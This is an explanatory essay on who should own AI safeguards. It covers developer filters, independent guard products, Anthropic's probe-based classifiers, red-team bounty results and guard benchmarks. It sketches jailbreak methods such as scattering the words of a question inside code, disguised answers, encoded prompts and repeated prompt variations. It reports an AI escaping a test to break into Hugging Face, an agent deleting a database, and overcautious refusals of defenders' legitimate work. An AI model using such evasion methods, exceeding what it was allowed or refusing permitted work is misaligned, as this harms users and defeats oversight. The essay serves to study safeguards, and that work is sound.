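# Who should supply AI safeguards: model developers or independent third parties

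## The places where a safeguard can sit and who can own it

AI safeguards are measures that keep an AI model from doing harm or helping people do it. The large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can write malicious code or help plan a fraud. When they work as agents, running commands, sending email or changing files, they can also cause damage that nobody asked for. Some safeguards come from developers, the companies that train the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Others come from cloud platforms that rent models out, businesses that build products on them, and specialist security firms. These parties have different information and make money in different ways, so they disagree about who should supply which safeguards.

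Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a strategy of defence-in-depth, in which developers combine measures in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards so that the failure of one does limited damage.

### One request, from the keyboard to the log

Suppose an insurer has built an assistant that can look up policies and send email for its claims staff. The insurer is a deployer, an organisation that builds a product or service on a model. Some deployers train their own models, but this one rents its model through a cloud platform. Someone with a stolen staff password asks the assistant to write a message that will trick policyholders into giving up their bank details. A safeguard could stop this in six places.

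| Where the safeguard sits | Who can see what passes through | Who can change it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's or vendor's filter | The deployer, and the vendor if the vendor hosts it | The deployer; the vendor updates the detection | The deployer |
| Cloud platform's filter | The platform's systems and the deployer | The platform; the deployer within limits | The deployer, often only with the platform's approval |
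| Checks on the developer's servers | The developer, including the model's internal state | The developer | The developer, for customers it has vetted |
| The model's training | The developer | The developer, or anyone who holds a copy of the model | Nobody, by a mere setting |
| Limits on what an agent may do | Whoever runs the software around the agent, usually the deployer | The same party | The same party |
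| Account monitoring | The developer, the cloud company or the deployer, depending on the contract | The developer or the cloud company | The developer or the cloud company, which may exempt a customer |

The insurer's own filter handles the request first. It is an external guard, a separate program that checks a model's inputs, outputs or actions. The AWS guide *Implementing safety guardrails for applications using Amazon SageMaker* shows how to set one up with Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to classify text. Llama Guard labels each request safe or unsafe and lists the categories of harm for any it labels unsafe. Unsafe requests get a stock reply without reaching the main model. If the request is safe, the main model answers it, and Llama Guard checks the answer before the user receives it. Llama Guard 3 covers 14 categories of harm and eight languages.

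At this point the insurer knows things that nobody further along knows, such as which employee is logged in and whether claims staff ever have reason to write to policyholders about bank details. It can also configure the safeguards as it chooses. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes a company's requests to many different models, offers guards that an administrator can set for a single team, run in a mode that only records problems, or allow to "fail open", so that requests go through unchecked when the guard is down. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski explain in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that engineers like such filters because the model needs no retraining, the team can update the filters separately, and one set serves many uses. They also warn that filters miss harm that depends on context, such as plausible but wrong financial advice. All three work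 for a company that sells AI governance, so they have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but their example is fair.

The cloud platform has its own filter, which on Microsoft's Foundry service can scan at four points: the user's prompt, the action an agent proposes to send to a tool, the tool's response, and the final answer. The two tool checks are still in preview and work only for agents. Microsoft gives models a default set of checks, which customers can adjust, but only customers it has approved can turn the content filters off. Microsoft explains that a customer's administrators can also require minimum controls on every model deployment in a subscription. An agent's guardrail completely overrides the model's, so a team that sets up an agent can end up with weaker checks than the colleagues who configured the model intended.

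The developer's checks come next. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes two layers of safeguards for its Gemini models. Core protections against severe harms, such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, run on every prompt and response, and customers cannot modify or disable them. Customers control a second set of filters, which are off by default according to Google's *Safety settings*. Anthropic uses control over its safeguards to sell the same underlying model in two forms, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations with a beneficial use in those fields can apply for Mythos. A developer can also check a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. Outside filters cannot access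 these activations on a hosted model.

If the request gets past all of this, the model itself may refuse. Developers train it to do so with safety examples and human feedback. In an example from AWS's guide, Llama 3 70B declines to explain how to hack into someone's computer. Customers cannot turn this off with a setting, but an attacker can still try a jailbreak, an input crafted to extract help that the model was trained to refuse. Anyone can also download an open-weight model's trained parameters and retrain it. The insurer knows little about what the original training covered. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) notes that under the EU's AI Act, the deployer becomes accountable for human oversight but typically cannot see the decisions the developer made earlier.

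Suppose the model writes the message and tries to send it to 4,000 policyholders. A rule in the surrounding software could require a manager's approval for any email to more than ten people. In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that agent safety belongs mainly in this surrounding software, in permissions, sandboxes (closed environments where an agent can do little damage) and logs, because training produces statistical tendencies that can fail silently, whereas a permission rule either holds or visibly breaks. They collected 52 incidents up to January 2026, including a coding agent that deleted a database during a code freeze, and assigned each to the layer of surrounding software that could have prevented or softened it. Their sorting shows how often such limits might have helped, but not how many of the same incidents better training would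 have prevented, because it covered only the surrounding layers.

An attacker may also avoid sending any single request that is obviously bad. A fraud requested in pieces, on different days and from different logins, looks like office work. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives a cruder example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one works. Somebody has to keep the prompts for a while and compare them to detect such attacks. Anthropic therefore began requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models on 9 June 2026, on every platform that offers them.

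The holder of those records changed more than once in the following months. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that model developers had never seen the prompts customers sent through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for renting out models. To use Fable 5 there, customers had to let Anthropic receive their prompts and outputs. The security researcher Chris Farris objected that Bedrock's entire value had been its neutrality between companies and model developers. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS now keeps Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, its staff may review what the classifiers flag, and the developer receives none of the traffic. AWS can also suspend customers who break the terms.

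Customers in regulated industries wanted more than that. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer can store the logs under its own encryption keys, automated detection looks for patterns across sessions and accounts, and alerts go to the customer's own reviewers. The public beta opened in November 2026. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that on Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring, and staff at neither Anthropic nor the cloud company can read the conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar scheme, in which OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert while the customer gets the full alert. With this kind of safeguard, one company may design the detection,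 a second may run it and a third may read the alerts, so any claim about who owns it needs to specify which role is meant.

### Misuse, alignment and two kinds of error

The stolen password is a case of misuse, in which a person uses a model to cause harm. Alignment is about how far the model itself pursues what its developers and users intend. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. If an honest claims handler had asked the assistant to tidy up some records, and the assistant had broken into another database to do so, a filter on the request would have found nothing wrong, because the request was harmless. Better training, limits on the assistant's actions, or monitoring of what it did might have prevented the break-in. A product that blocks jailbreaks may therefore do very little about alignment.

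Every filter also makes two kinds of mistake. Suppose the insurer's guard handles 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and blocks 18 of the harmful ones and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Its miss rate, the share of harmful requests it lets through, is 2/20, or 10%. Its false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests it blocks, is 49/980, or 5%. Even at that low rate, 49 of the 67 blocked requests, nearly three in four, came from people doing their jobs. False refusals affect some jobs more than others. AWS mentions police analysts who review threats and health workers who process notes on patients in crisis.

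If a second guard has the same rates and the two err independently, the combined miss rate falls to 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, and the false refusal rate rises to 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%. If both guards miss the same two requests, the miss rate stays at 10% and the second guard adds no protection. The benefit of stacking safeguards depends on how differently they fail, which is one reason it matters who makes them.

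### External and independent

Whether an external guard is independent depends on who makes it, not where it sits. Model developers supply external guards such as Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian, and OpenAI's moderation service, which other companies can call. LiteLLM's catalogue lists products from OpenAI, IBM, Google, Microsoft and Amazon beside those of security specialists such as Lasso Security. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a directory of 17 such products, also includes both kinds of supplier.

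An independent vendor sells safeguards for models it does not develop, so whether a vendor is independent depends on which model its safeguard protects. Meta is checking its own model when Llama Guard screens Llama, but not when it screens Claude. Meta has no share in Claude's sales, although it has a different interest as Anthropic's rival. Cloud platforms are hard to classify for the same reason. Farris's "neutral place" is not entirely neutral, because Amazon offers its own models on Bedrock alongside those of other companies.

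In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent argued that deployers bear the main responsibility for privacy because they choose the model's supplier and decide what data to send and how long to keep it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that nobody in the chain from developer to user has a complete picture of how the system works, which is a reason to be cautious about putting the whole burden on one party.

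### The two positions

The case for developer ownership rests on access, scale and responsibility. The developer knows how it trained the model, can retrain it, and can read activations that an outside filter on a hosted model cannot. One change by the developer protects every product built on the model, including those of small firms with no security staff, and the developer can use what it learns from an attack on one customer to protect the rest. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of the EU's AI Act, makes this argument for certain risks, saying that a developer can limit a model's capacity to generate prohibited content or reproduce sensitive training data more reliably than many downstream builders with overlapping safeguards. Supporters also argue that because the developer created the capability and profits from it, it should not be able to leave the precautions to its customers.

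One argument for independent ownership is that a developer loses sales when its safeguards turn paying customers away and damages its reputation when it reports that they failed, whereas a vendor that sells only safeguards has no stake in how well any model sells. An independent guard can also apply one policy across many models. AWS notes that each developer on Bedrock has its own acceptable-use policy, and a company that uses models from four of them might prefer a single set of rules that stays the same when it changes models. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that the developer now selects the categories of risk, sets the thresholds and judges its own precautions sufficient, so the party whose conduct is in question decides which risks society should tolerate. The paper accepts that safeguards in the model are necessary and leaves open how well they work, but it objects that nobody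 else gets to decide when they are enough.

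## Anthropic's classifiers: a safeguard that uses the model's internals

The case for letting developers own safeguards depends heavily on their access to activations. Anthropic has built a safeguard that uses this access and published test results for it, so we can estimate how much the access helps.

Anthropic's safeguard, Constitutional Classifiers, uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to sort text into allowed and forbidden. To train a classifier, Anthropic writes a "constitution" of rules in plain English and uses a model to generate artificial conversations based on them. One rule might be that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first version, which had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for Claude's answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*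 reports that this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but used 23.7% more computing power and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. Participants in a public bounty programme found one universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many requests.

### How the new system works

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two ways around the old pair of filters. An attacker could scatter the words of a forbidden question across a computer program and ask Claude to put them back together. Or the attacker could have Claude disguise its answer, for instance by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which looks harmless to a filter that checks only the answer. Such tricks make the model less competent. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack but only to 49%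 under another, so a cleverer disguise might lower the score even less.

The team's remedy was an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the prompt while Claude is still writing. It cost 50% more to run than the old pair. To bring the cost down, they put a cheap check in front of it, and the cheapest check they found was a probe, a small classifier that reads activations. The finished system has four steps:

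1. As Claude writes each token (a word or piece of a word), the probe computes a harm score from Claude's activations.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, nothing else happens. About 94.5% of traffic ends here.
3. If the score crosses the threshold, a larger classifier, which the team built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, checks both sides of the conversation.
4. The system combines the two scores and refuses the request if the total is too high.

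The probe itself is a single formula. At token t it computes

p(t) = σ(w · a(t) + b)

Here a(t) is the list of Claude's activations at that token, taken from all its layers (the successive stages of its computation). The list w has one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until harmful exchanges score near 1 and harmless ones near 0.

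The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but a dangerous conversation may open with harmless chat. Ordinary training would push the probe to score that chat as harmful too. The team therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens that already scored as most harmful, so that the probe could still score the opening as harmless. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word would not trigger the classifier. Both changes made the probe better at catching jailbreaks.

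Reusing activations takes little extra compute because Claude has to compute them anyway to write its next token. The probe adds one multiplication and one addition for each activation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, so the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A vendor that receives only text has to use a separate guard that processes the text from scratch. A guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe.

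For the traffic that reaches the larger classifier, the final score is

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

where each z is a score before σ converts it. Suppose the probe gives 2, which on its own would mean an 88% chance of harm, and the classifier gives −3, or about 5%. The sum is −0.25, or 44%, so a confident classifier can overrule a worried probe. Combining them helps because they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, the probe did almost as well as the Haiku-based classifier, and the two together did much better than either alone. Pairing the Haiku-based classifier with another text classifier helped much less, because their scores were more alike.

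### What the tests measured, and who ran them

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, starting with their own rebuilt version of the old one:

| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
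| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The paper's reported 40-fold reduction in computing is the drop from 150 to 3.5. Compared with the old system, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates that the remaining computing is roughly 1% of what is needed to run Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the rebuilt version of the original refused only 0.073% of requests, and two of the new system's predecessors refused less than it does. The 0.05% comes from a trial in December 2025, in which the classifiers scored a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 alongside the normal service. Most requests have nothing to do with chemistry or biology, and the team found that the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific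 requests more often than the text classifiers did. A working biologist could therefore be refused far more often than the average suggests, but the paper doesn't break down refusals by occupation.

To measure robustness, Anthropic paid people to attack the system, a practice known as red-teaming. Participants in a bounty programme, which the company HackerOne helped to run, received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $35,000 for finding one technique that got detailed answers to all eight. A language model graded each answer against a checklist drawn from an unguarded model's answers, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded one. The grading instructions in *Constitutional Classifiers* also cover technical depth and concrete steps. An attack that passed on more than five questions counted as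 high-risk.

In 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, the participants found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours, and no universal one. That is an impressive result, but a single success is weak evidence for ranking the systems. If the probe had left the previous system's rate unchanged, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about half the time. The tests therefore support the claim that the probe cut the safeguard's compute to an eighth without an obvious loss of security, but they don't establish that it made the safeguard stronger. The evidence of improvement over the original pair of filters is better, though the guarded models and some of the questions changed between the tests.

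Another reason for caution, given in a footnote, is that bounty hunters had failed to find a universal jailbreak for the previous system too, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

Only Anthropic employees wrote the paper, and the company also wrote the rules and set the pass mark. But outsiders did much of the attacking. Besides the bounty hunters, the UK's AI Security Institute, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the research group FAR.AI red-teamed various versions, according to the paper. Anthropic has said the two government bodies' work materially improved its security.

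Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak the public model or count how often it refuses their own requests. Another developer can rebuild the method from the published formulas. But nobody outside Anthropic can check the 0.05% figure without the company's traffic, or find out how many real attacks get through.

### What a guard without activations loses

A guard that reads only text is slower and costs more. It is harder to say whether it is also less accurate. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, tested this in September on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They ran prompts through Llama and trained a small neural network on the final layer's 4,096 activations at the last token to label each prompt harmful or harmless. This probe has 12.6 million parameters, less than 0.2% as many as Llama.

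The reported F1 scores combine the share of flagged items that were harmful with the share of harmful items that the probe caught. The probe scored 99.1% on the WildJailbreak dataset, 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0. On AEGIS 2.0 it beat two much larger external guards, WildGuard (81.9%) and Llama Guard 3 (77.3%). On BeaverTails it beat Llama Guard 2 (71.8%) but lost to four other external models, the best of which scored 89.9%.

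The 99.1% is the least informative of these numbers. Despite the dataset's name, Khatri and colleagues used only its plain requests and left out the disguised ones, so the result is weak evidence about jailbreaks. They trained their probe on examples from the same datasets they tested it on, an advantage that a general-purpose guard often lacks. They also took the other guards' scores from other papers instead of running the guards themselves. The experiment covers only one fairly small model. Khatri works at a company, Wrynx.

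The results fit with Anthropic's, where the Haiku-based classifier slightly outperformed the probe on its own. So a good external guard can match a probe on accuracy, at least on ordinary requests. But it takes more compute, and it lacks the benefit of combining two kinds of evidence that fail differently. It also adds delay, because its checks add to the model's running time and may involve network trips. Khatri and colleagues' probe ran alongside the model and took under a millisecond, while the model typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds to generate its text. They add that a probe can stop a bad answer halfway, but Anthropic's exchange classifier also checks answers as Claude writes them, so this advantage is smaller than it looks.

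Khatri and colleagues don't work for Meta, but they could build the probe because anyone can download and run Llama. The access argument therefore favours whoever runs the model, even if another company trained it. A bank that hosts an open-weight model on its own machines could build a probe or hire a vendor to do it. To do the same for a closed model such as Claude, the bank would need the developer's cooperation.

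### Whether outsiders could get the signal

Developers have good reasons not to share the activations themselves. In the 46-layer example, each token produces about 188,000 numbers, so a 500-token answer would come with nearly 190 megabytes of data at two bytes per number. The activations also carry information about what the customer typed, so they would need as much protection as the prompts. A rival might use them to help train a copy of the model.

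Sharing only the probe's score would reveal much less. A vendor could add the score to the result from its own guard, much as Anthropic adds the two in its own system. But an attacker could sign up as a customer and use the scores to refine an attack. At present, an attacker mostly learns whether an attempt worked. With a score, they could see that one rewording lowered the number from 0.9 to 0.7 and keep revising in that direction. Khatri and colleagues argue that defenders gain an advantage because attackers can't observe the internal signal, and publishing it would reduce that advantage. A developer could reduce the risk by giving scores only to vetted vendors or by rounding them to a few levels.

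In a more promising arrangement, the vendor would send the developer labelled examples of what its customers want to block, and the developer would train a probe on them and run it. The vendor would decide what counts as harmful, while the activations would stay on the developer's servers. Each probe would take 377,000 operations per token, so even dozens of them would add little computation. The vendor would still have to trust the developer to run its probe faithfully.

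Anthropic's offering so far is more limited, since its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards give customers the logs and alerts but not the detection itself. More than 100 customers advised on the design, though Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that they were a self-selected group of large buyers.

### One threshold for every customer

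When a single company owns the safeguard, its choice of threshold affects everyone who uses the model. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, because a classifier without this "safety margin" would miss more of the dangerous ones. It made the margin much larger for Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, than for any earlier model.

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and sent them to a less capable model. It argued that the alternative was to delay the whole release by weeks or months. In August it rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from internal and external experts, then retrained the classifier. In its tests, the new classifier diverted about 85% fewer queries. People could now ask about their lab results, but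 virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. The trade-off may well have been reasonable given the danger of biological weapons, but a hospital that wanted a different balance had no way to choose one.

Sole ownership also makes it easy to hide a safeguard. Anthropic limited how much Fable 5 would help people develop frontier AI models, and at first said these limits would be invisible, so users would not know when a weaker model had answered them. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that Anthropic cited concerns about accelerated AI development, while critics suspected it of trying not to help its competitors. After a backlash, the company made the limits visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). Outsiders might never have noticed the limits if Anthropic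 had not announced them.

Every customer then lost access because of a flaw in the safeguards. Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to do cybersecurity work it was supposed to refuse, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls on the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) puts the government's letter at about 5:30 p.m. and the loss of access at about 10 p.m. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it could comply only by suspending access for everyone.

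Anthropic (2026) disputed the jailbreak's severity, saying the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work and that several other models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which The Decoder reports blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 returned at the start of July. Anthropic acknowledged in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Because the safeguard was centrally owned, both the fix and the extra false alarms reached every user within weeks.

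Anthropic has since become more open about what it intends to block. It lists four categories of cybersecurity work, ranging from ransomware, which it intends always to block, to debugging and log analysis, which it intends to allow. It has also drafted a scale that rates the severity of a jailbreak by how much an attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. A shared scale might have helped in the argument over Amazon's report. But customers still can't see or change the exact threshold.

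The hardest category for a central owner is what Anthropic calls high-risk dual use. It includes penetration testing, in which security professionals break into a client's systems with permission to find the weak points. Anthropic writes that this work is distinguished from a crime by who is doing it and under what authorisation. The professional's employer can often establish those facts, but a classifier can't do so from the conversation, however good its access to activations.

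### The "safety penalty"

Security teams have complained about this. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the technology company Cisco, described a "safety penalty" for defenders when a model refuses to untangle malware or explain a working exploit. The analyst then has to do the job by hand. Attackers avoid the penalty because they can use open-weight models with few restrictions or strip the safety training from them.

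Its main example is an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, the model refused. The company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Talos notes that most organisations would not have the skills to switch so quickly.

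Talos wants organisations to control the safeguards on the models they use for defence. It suggests that they host their own models, rent private capacity for them, or set up a gateway that passes refused requests to a less restricted model. Its most ambitious idea is for companies in the same industry to fund and govern a shared model. It concedes that each option has problems, including the cost of hardware and the difficulty of agreeing on rules.

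Cisco sells security products, including safeguards for AI models, so it would benefit if customers stopped relying on the developers' own. Talos also gives no figures for how often defenders are refused, though it sensibly tells them to start counting refusals. The Hugging Face case still shows that refusals can seriously hinder defenders. It supports giving known defenders looser limits, which is a weaker conclusion than that every organisation should set its own. A stolen account at a company with no limits would be very useful to an attacker.

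### Vetted access

Developers respond by loosening the safeguards for customers they have checked. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026. Defense Access is the lowest and the only one open to individuals. Red Team Access and Specialized Access are for organisations, and Anthropic reviews every applicant for Specialized Access together with the US government. Approved customers get models with fewer blocks, including Mythos 5.1. Biologists have a similar scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program.

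This deals with much of Talos's complaint by letting Anthropic take account of who is asking, which a classifier can't do, without removing the limits for everyone. But it helps only those who apply in time. Anthropic aims to answer within seven business days, which is far too long for a company that has just discovered a break-in. Customers generally have to let Anthropic or their cloud provider retain data for monitoring, though some are exempt. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

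The programme also gives Anthropic power over independent security vendors. An approved company may use the models on its own code and systems, but it needs separate approval for each security service its staff want to provide to clients using them. If it wants to sell a product built on the models, such as a vulnerability scanner that customers run themselves, it can only register its interest, because Anthropic is not yet reviewing those applications. This restriction has a safety reason, since a badly designed product could pass the capabilities on to anyone, but it still means that a model developer decides which security firms may build on its best models. SecurityBrief quotes Mark Lambert of ArmorCode, a security firm that had to wait for permission itself, welcoming verified access on the grounds that attackers "have never waited for permission to use powerful AI".

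### Anthropic's pause on new releases

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, because they "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Johnson (2026) quotes the passage in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The pause is separate from the six-week delay in the headlines, which postponed the next model's initial training, as Ortutay (2026) explains in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

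The pause is evidence against the simplest version of the conflict-of-interest argument, in which a company that sells models will always release them despite the risks. Anthropic held back products it could have sold. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following. Investors did not seem to mind, as the shares closed 15.9% higher that day, though the essay covered much besides the pause.

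But the passage does not specify the standard, how far short the classifiers fell or which test they must pass. The January paper is detailed but helps little here, because it covers an older model and only weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic has given outside evaluators employee-like access, which might let them judge whether the classifiers have improved enough, but Anthropic still decides whether to resume releases.

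## Guard products added from outside: what tests show

Customers that don't want to rely on the developer's judgement can add an external guard, and researchers have now tested dozens of these guards. A guard that does very well on one kind of request often does badly on another. Most of the tests don't include products from independent vendors.

### Medical questions

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested four guards on medical questions, where the same fact can help a doctor or a poisoner. Language models drafted the 1,100 harmful queries, which cover ten categories such as covert poisoning and deliberate overdose. People with medical backgrounds then removed or rewrote the unconvincing ones. About 40% of the harmful queries are disguised as professional questions, for example from someone preparing a toxicology report. The 1,000 harmless queries came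 from US medical licensing exams.

| Guard | Maker | Harmful queries caught | Harmless queries blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Meta | 98.6% | 7.4% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Google | 98.5% | 5.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | IBM | 97.5% | 3.8% |
| Moderation service | OpenAI | 46.0% | 0.2% |

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. An appendix lists false refusal rates of 6.4% for Llama Guard, 1.3% for ShieldGemma and 0.1% for OpenAI's service. ShieldGemma's raw count is 1,044 catches out of 1,100, which is 94.9% rather than 98.5%. With either set of figures, OpenAI's service rarely blocks a harmless query but misses more than half of the harmful ones, while the other three catch nearly all the harmful queries and block many more harmless ones.

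Harmful requests are rare in most real services, so even a low rate of false refusals can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a health service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Llama Guard would catch 986 of them but also block 73,926 of the 999,000 harmless ones. OpenAI's service would catch 460 and block 1,998. About one in 76 of the requests Llama Guard blocked would be harmful, compared with roughly one in five for OpenAI's service. Switching from OpenAI's service to Llama Guard would stop 526 more harmful requests and block 71,928 more harmless ones, or about 137 for each additional harmful one.

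Whether 137 is too many depends on who is asking and what they could do with the answer. A company that makes software for hospital pharmacists would probably find that number intolerable, since its users have to ask about dangerous doses. The deployer usually knows this better than the developer or the vendor. But the deployer also loses customers when its guard refuses them, and the victim of a poisoning is usually not a customer, so if left to itself it may set the guard too loosely.

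The real false refusal rate could be higher than 7.4%. Exam questions are neatly written and mostly about diagnosis, whereas a frightened parent who asks how many tablets are dangerous sounds a lot like someone planning an overdose. Even when the guard is right to block a query, the user can lose useful advice. Li and colleagues scored how often a model declined a harmful query while still giving safe and useful advice. Llama 3.1 8B scored 96.2 out of 100 on its own but 1.3 with Llama Guard added, because the guard replaced the model's careful refusals with a stock message. A deployer could recover some of this loss with a better message, such as one that includes a crisis line number.

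### The same guards on other requests

Llama Guard 3 1B did much worse in a broader test. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 18 guards on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. The 57% that were harmful covered nine kinds of risk and ten attack strategies, and the harmless ones came from real conversations. Llama Guard 3 1B had an F1 score of 48%, compared with 96% calculated from its counts in the medical test. The medical test was probably easier, since an exam question looks very different from a request for help with a poisoning.

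The best guard on prompts was PolyGuard 8B, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the research institute Ai2, which scored 91%. It missed 9.6% of harmful prompts and blocked 9.1% of harmless ones. Guards did worse on the reasoning that many models now write before they answer, with an average F1 of 66%, compared with 76% on prompts. They did worst on prompts where the attacker had put the request into a simple code. No guard scored above 55% on these, and PolyGuard scored below 5%.

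Harmless text in a prompt can also change a guard's verdict. Many business assistants search a company's files and add relevant passages to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Llama Guard and two general OpenAI models set up as guards on 6,795 harmful queries, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages attached. The passages changed the verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4's verdict changed in 24% of cases. When the guards checked answers instead of queries, 8.4% of verdicts changed, and in a sample of 150 that the researchers labelled by hand, 64% of the changes were for the worse.

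Adding just one passage was enough to cause most of the trouble. On harmless queries, the passages changed about 14% of verdicts, but most of those changes corrected false alarms. The researchers suspect that guards associate encyclopaedic text with safety, which pushes every verdict towards "safe". Telling the guards to ignore the passages reduced the changes only slightly, as did having one guard reason for longer.

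This result favours guards that run on the deployer's side. The deployer's software assembles the prompt, so it can send the user's question to the guard before adding any passages. A guard on the developer's servers usually receives the question and passages mixed together. The deployer would still need a separate check on the passages, in case someone has planted instructions in them.

Cloud platforms' own filters vary just as much. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares three large, unnamed platforms. Unit 42 ran the same model on all three, set every filter to its strictest level and finished testing before 10 March 2025. It used 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks, which it picked because they had worked before.

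| Platform | Jailbreaks stopped by the prompt filter (of 123) | Harmless prompts blocked (of 1,000) | Jailbreaks stopped by the answer filter, of the 14 the model didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 112 | 6 | 13 |
| 3 | 114 | 131 | 8 |

Platform 3 stopped two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 at the prompt stage but also blocked 125 more harmless prompts, most of them questions about mathematics. A customer who compared only the share of attacks caught would have thought the two equally good.

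Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells products that compete with these filters, so it benefits if they appear to perform badly. It left its own products out of the comparison, and because the platforms are anonymous, customers can't use the results to choose a platform. But Unit 42 also reported a finding that goes against its commercial interest, which is that the model's own training stopped 109 of the 123 jailbreaks without any filter.

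### Tests of independent vendors' products

None of the tests so far includes a product from an independent vendor. Apart from PolyGuard and Ai2's WildGuard, the guards in *TRACE* come from Meta, Google, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Alibaba. She et al. used only models from Meta and OpenAI, and Unit 42 tested only what the platforms supply. The developers' guards are easy to download and run, which may be why researchers test them so often.

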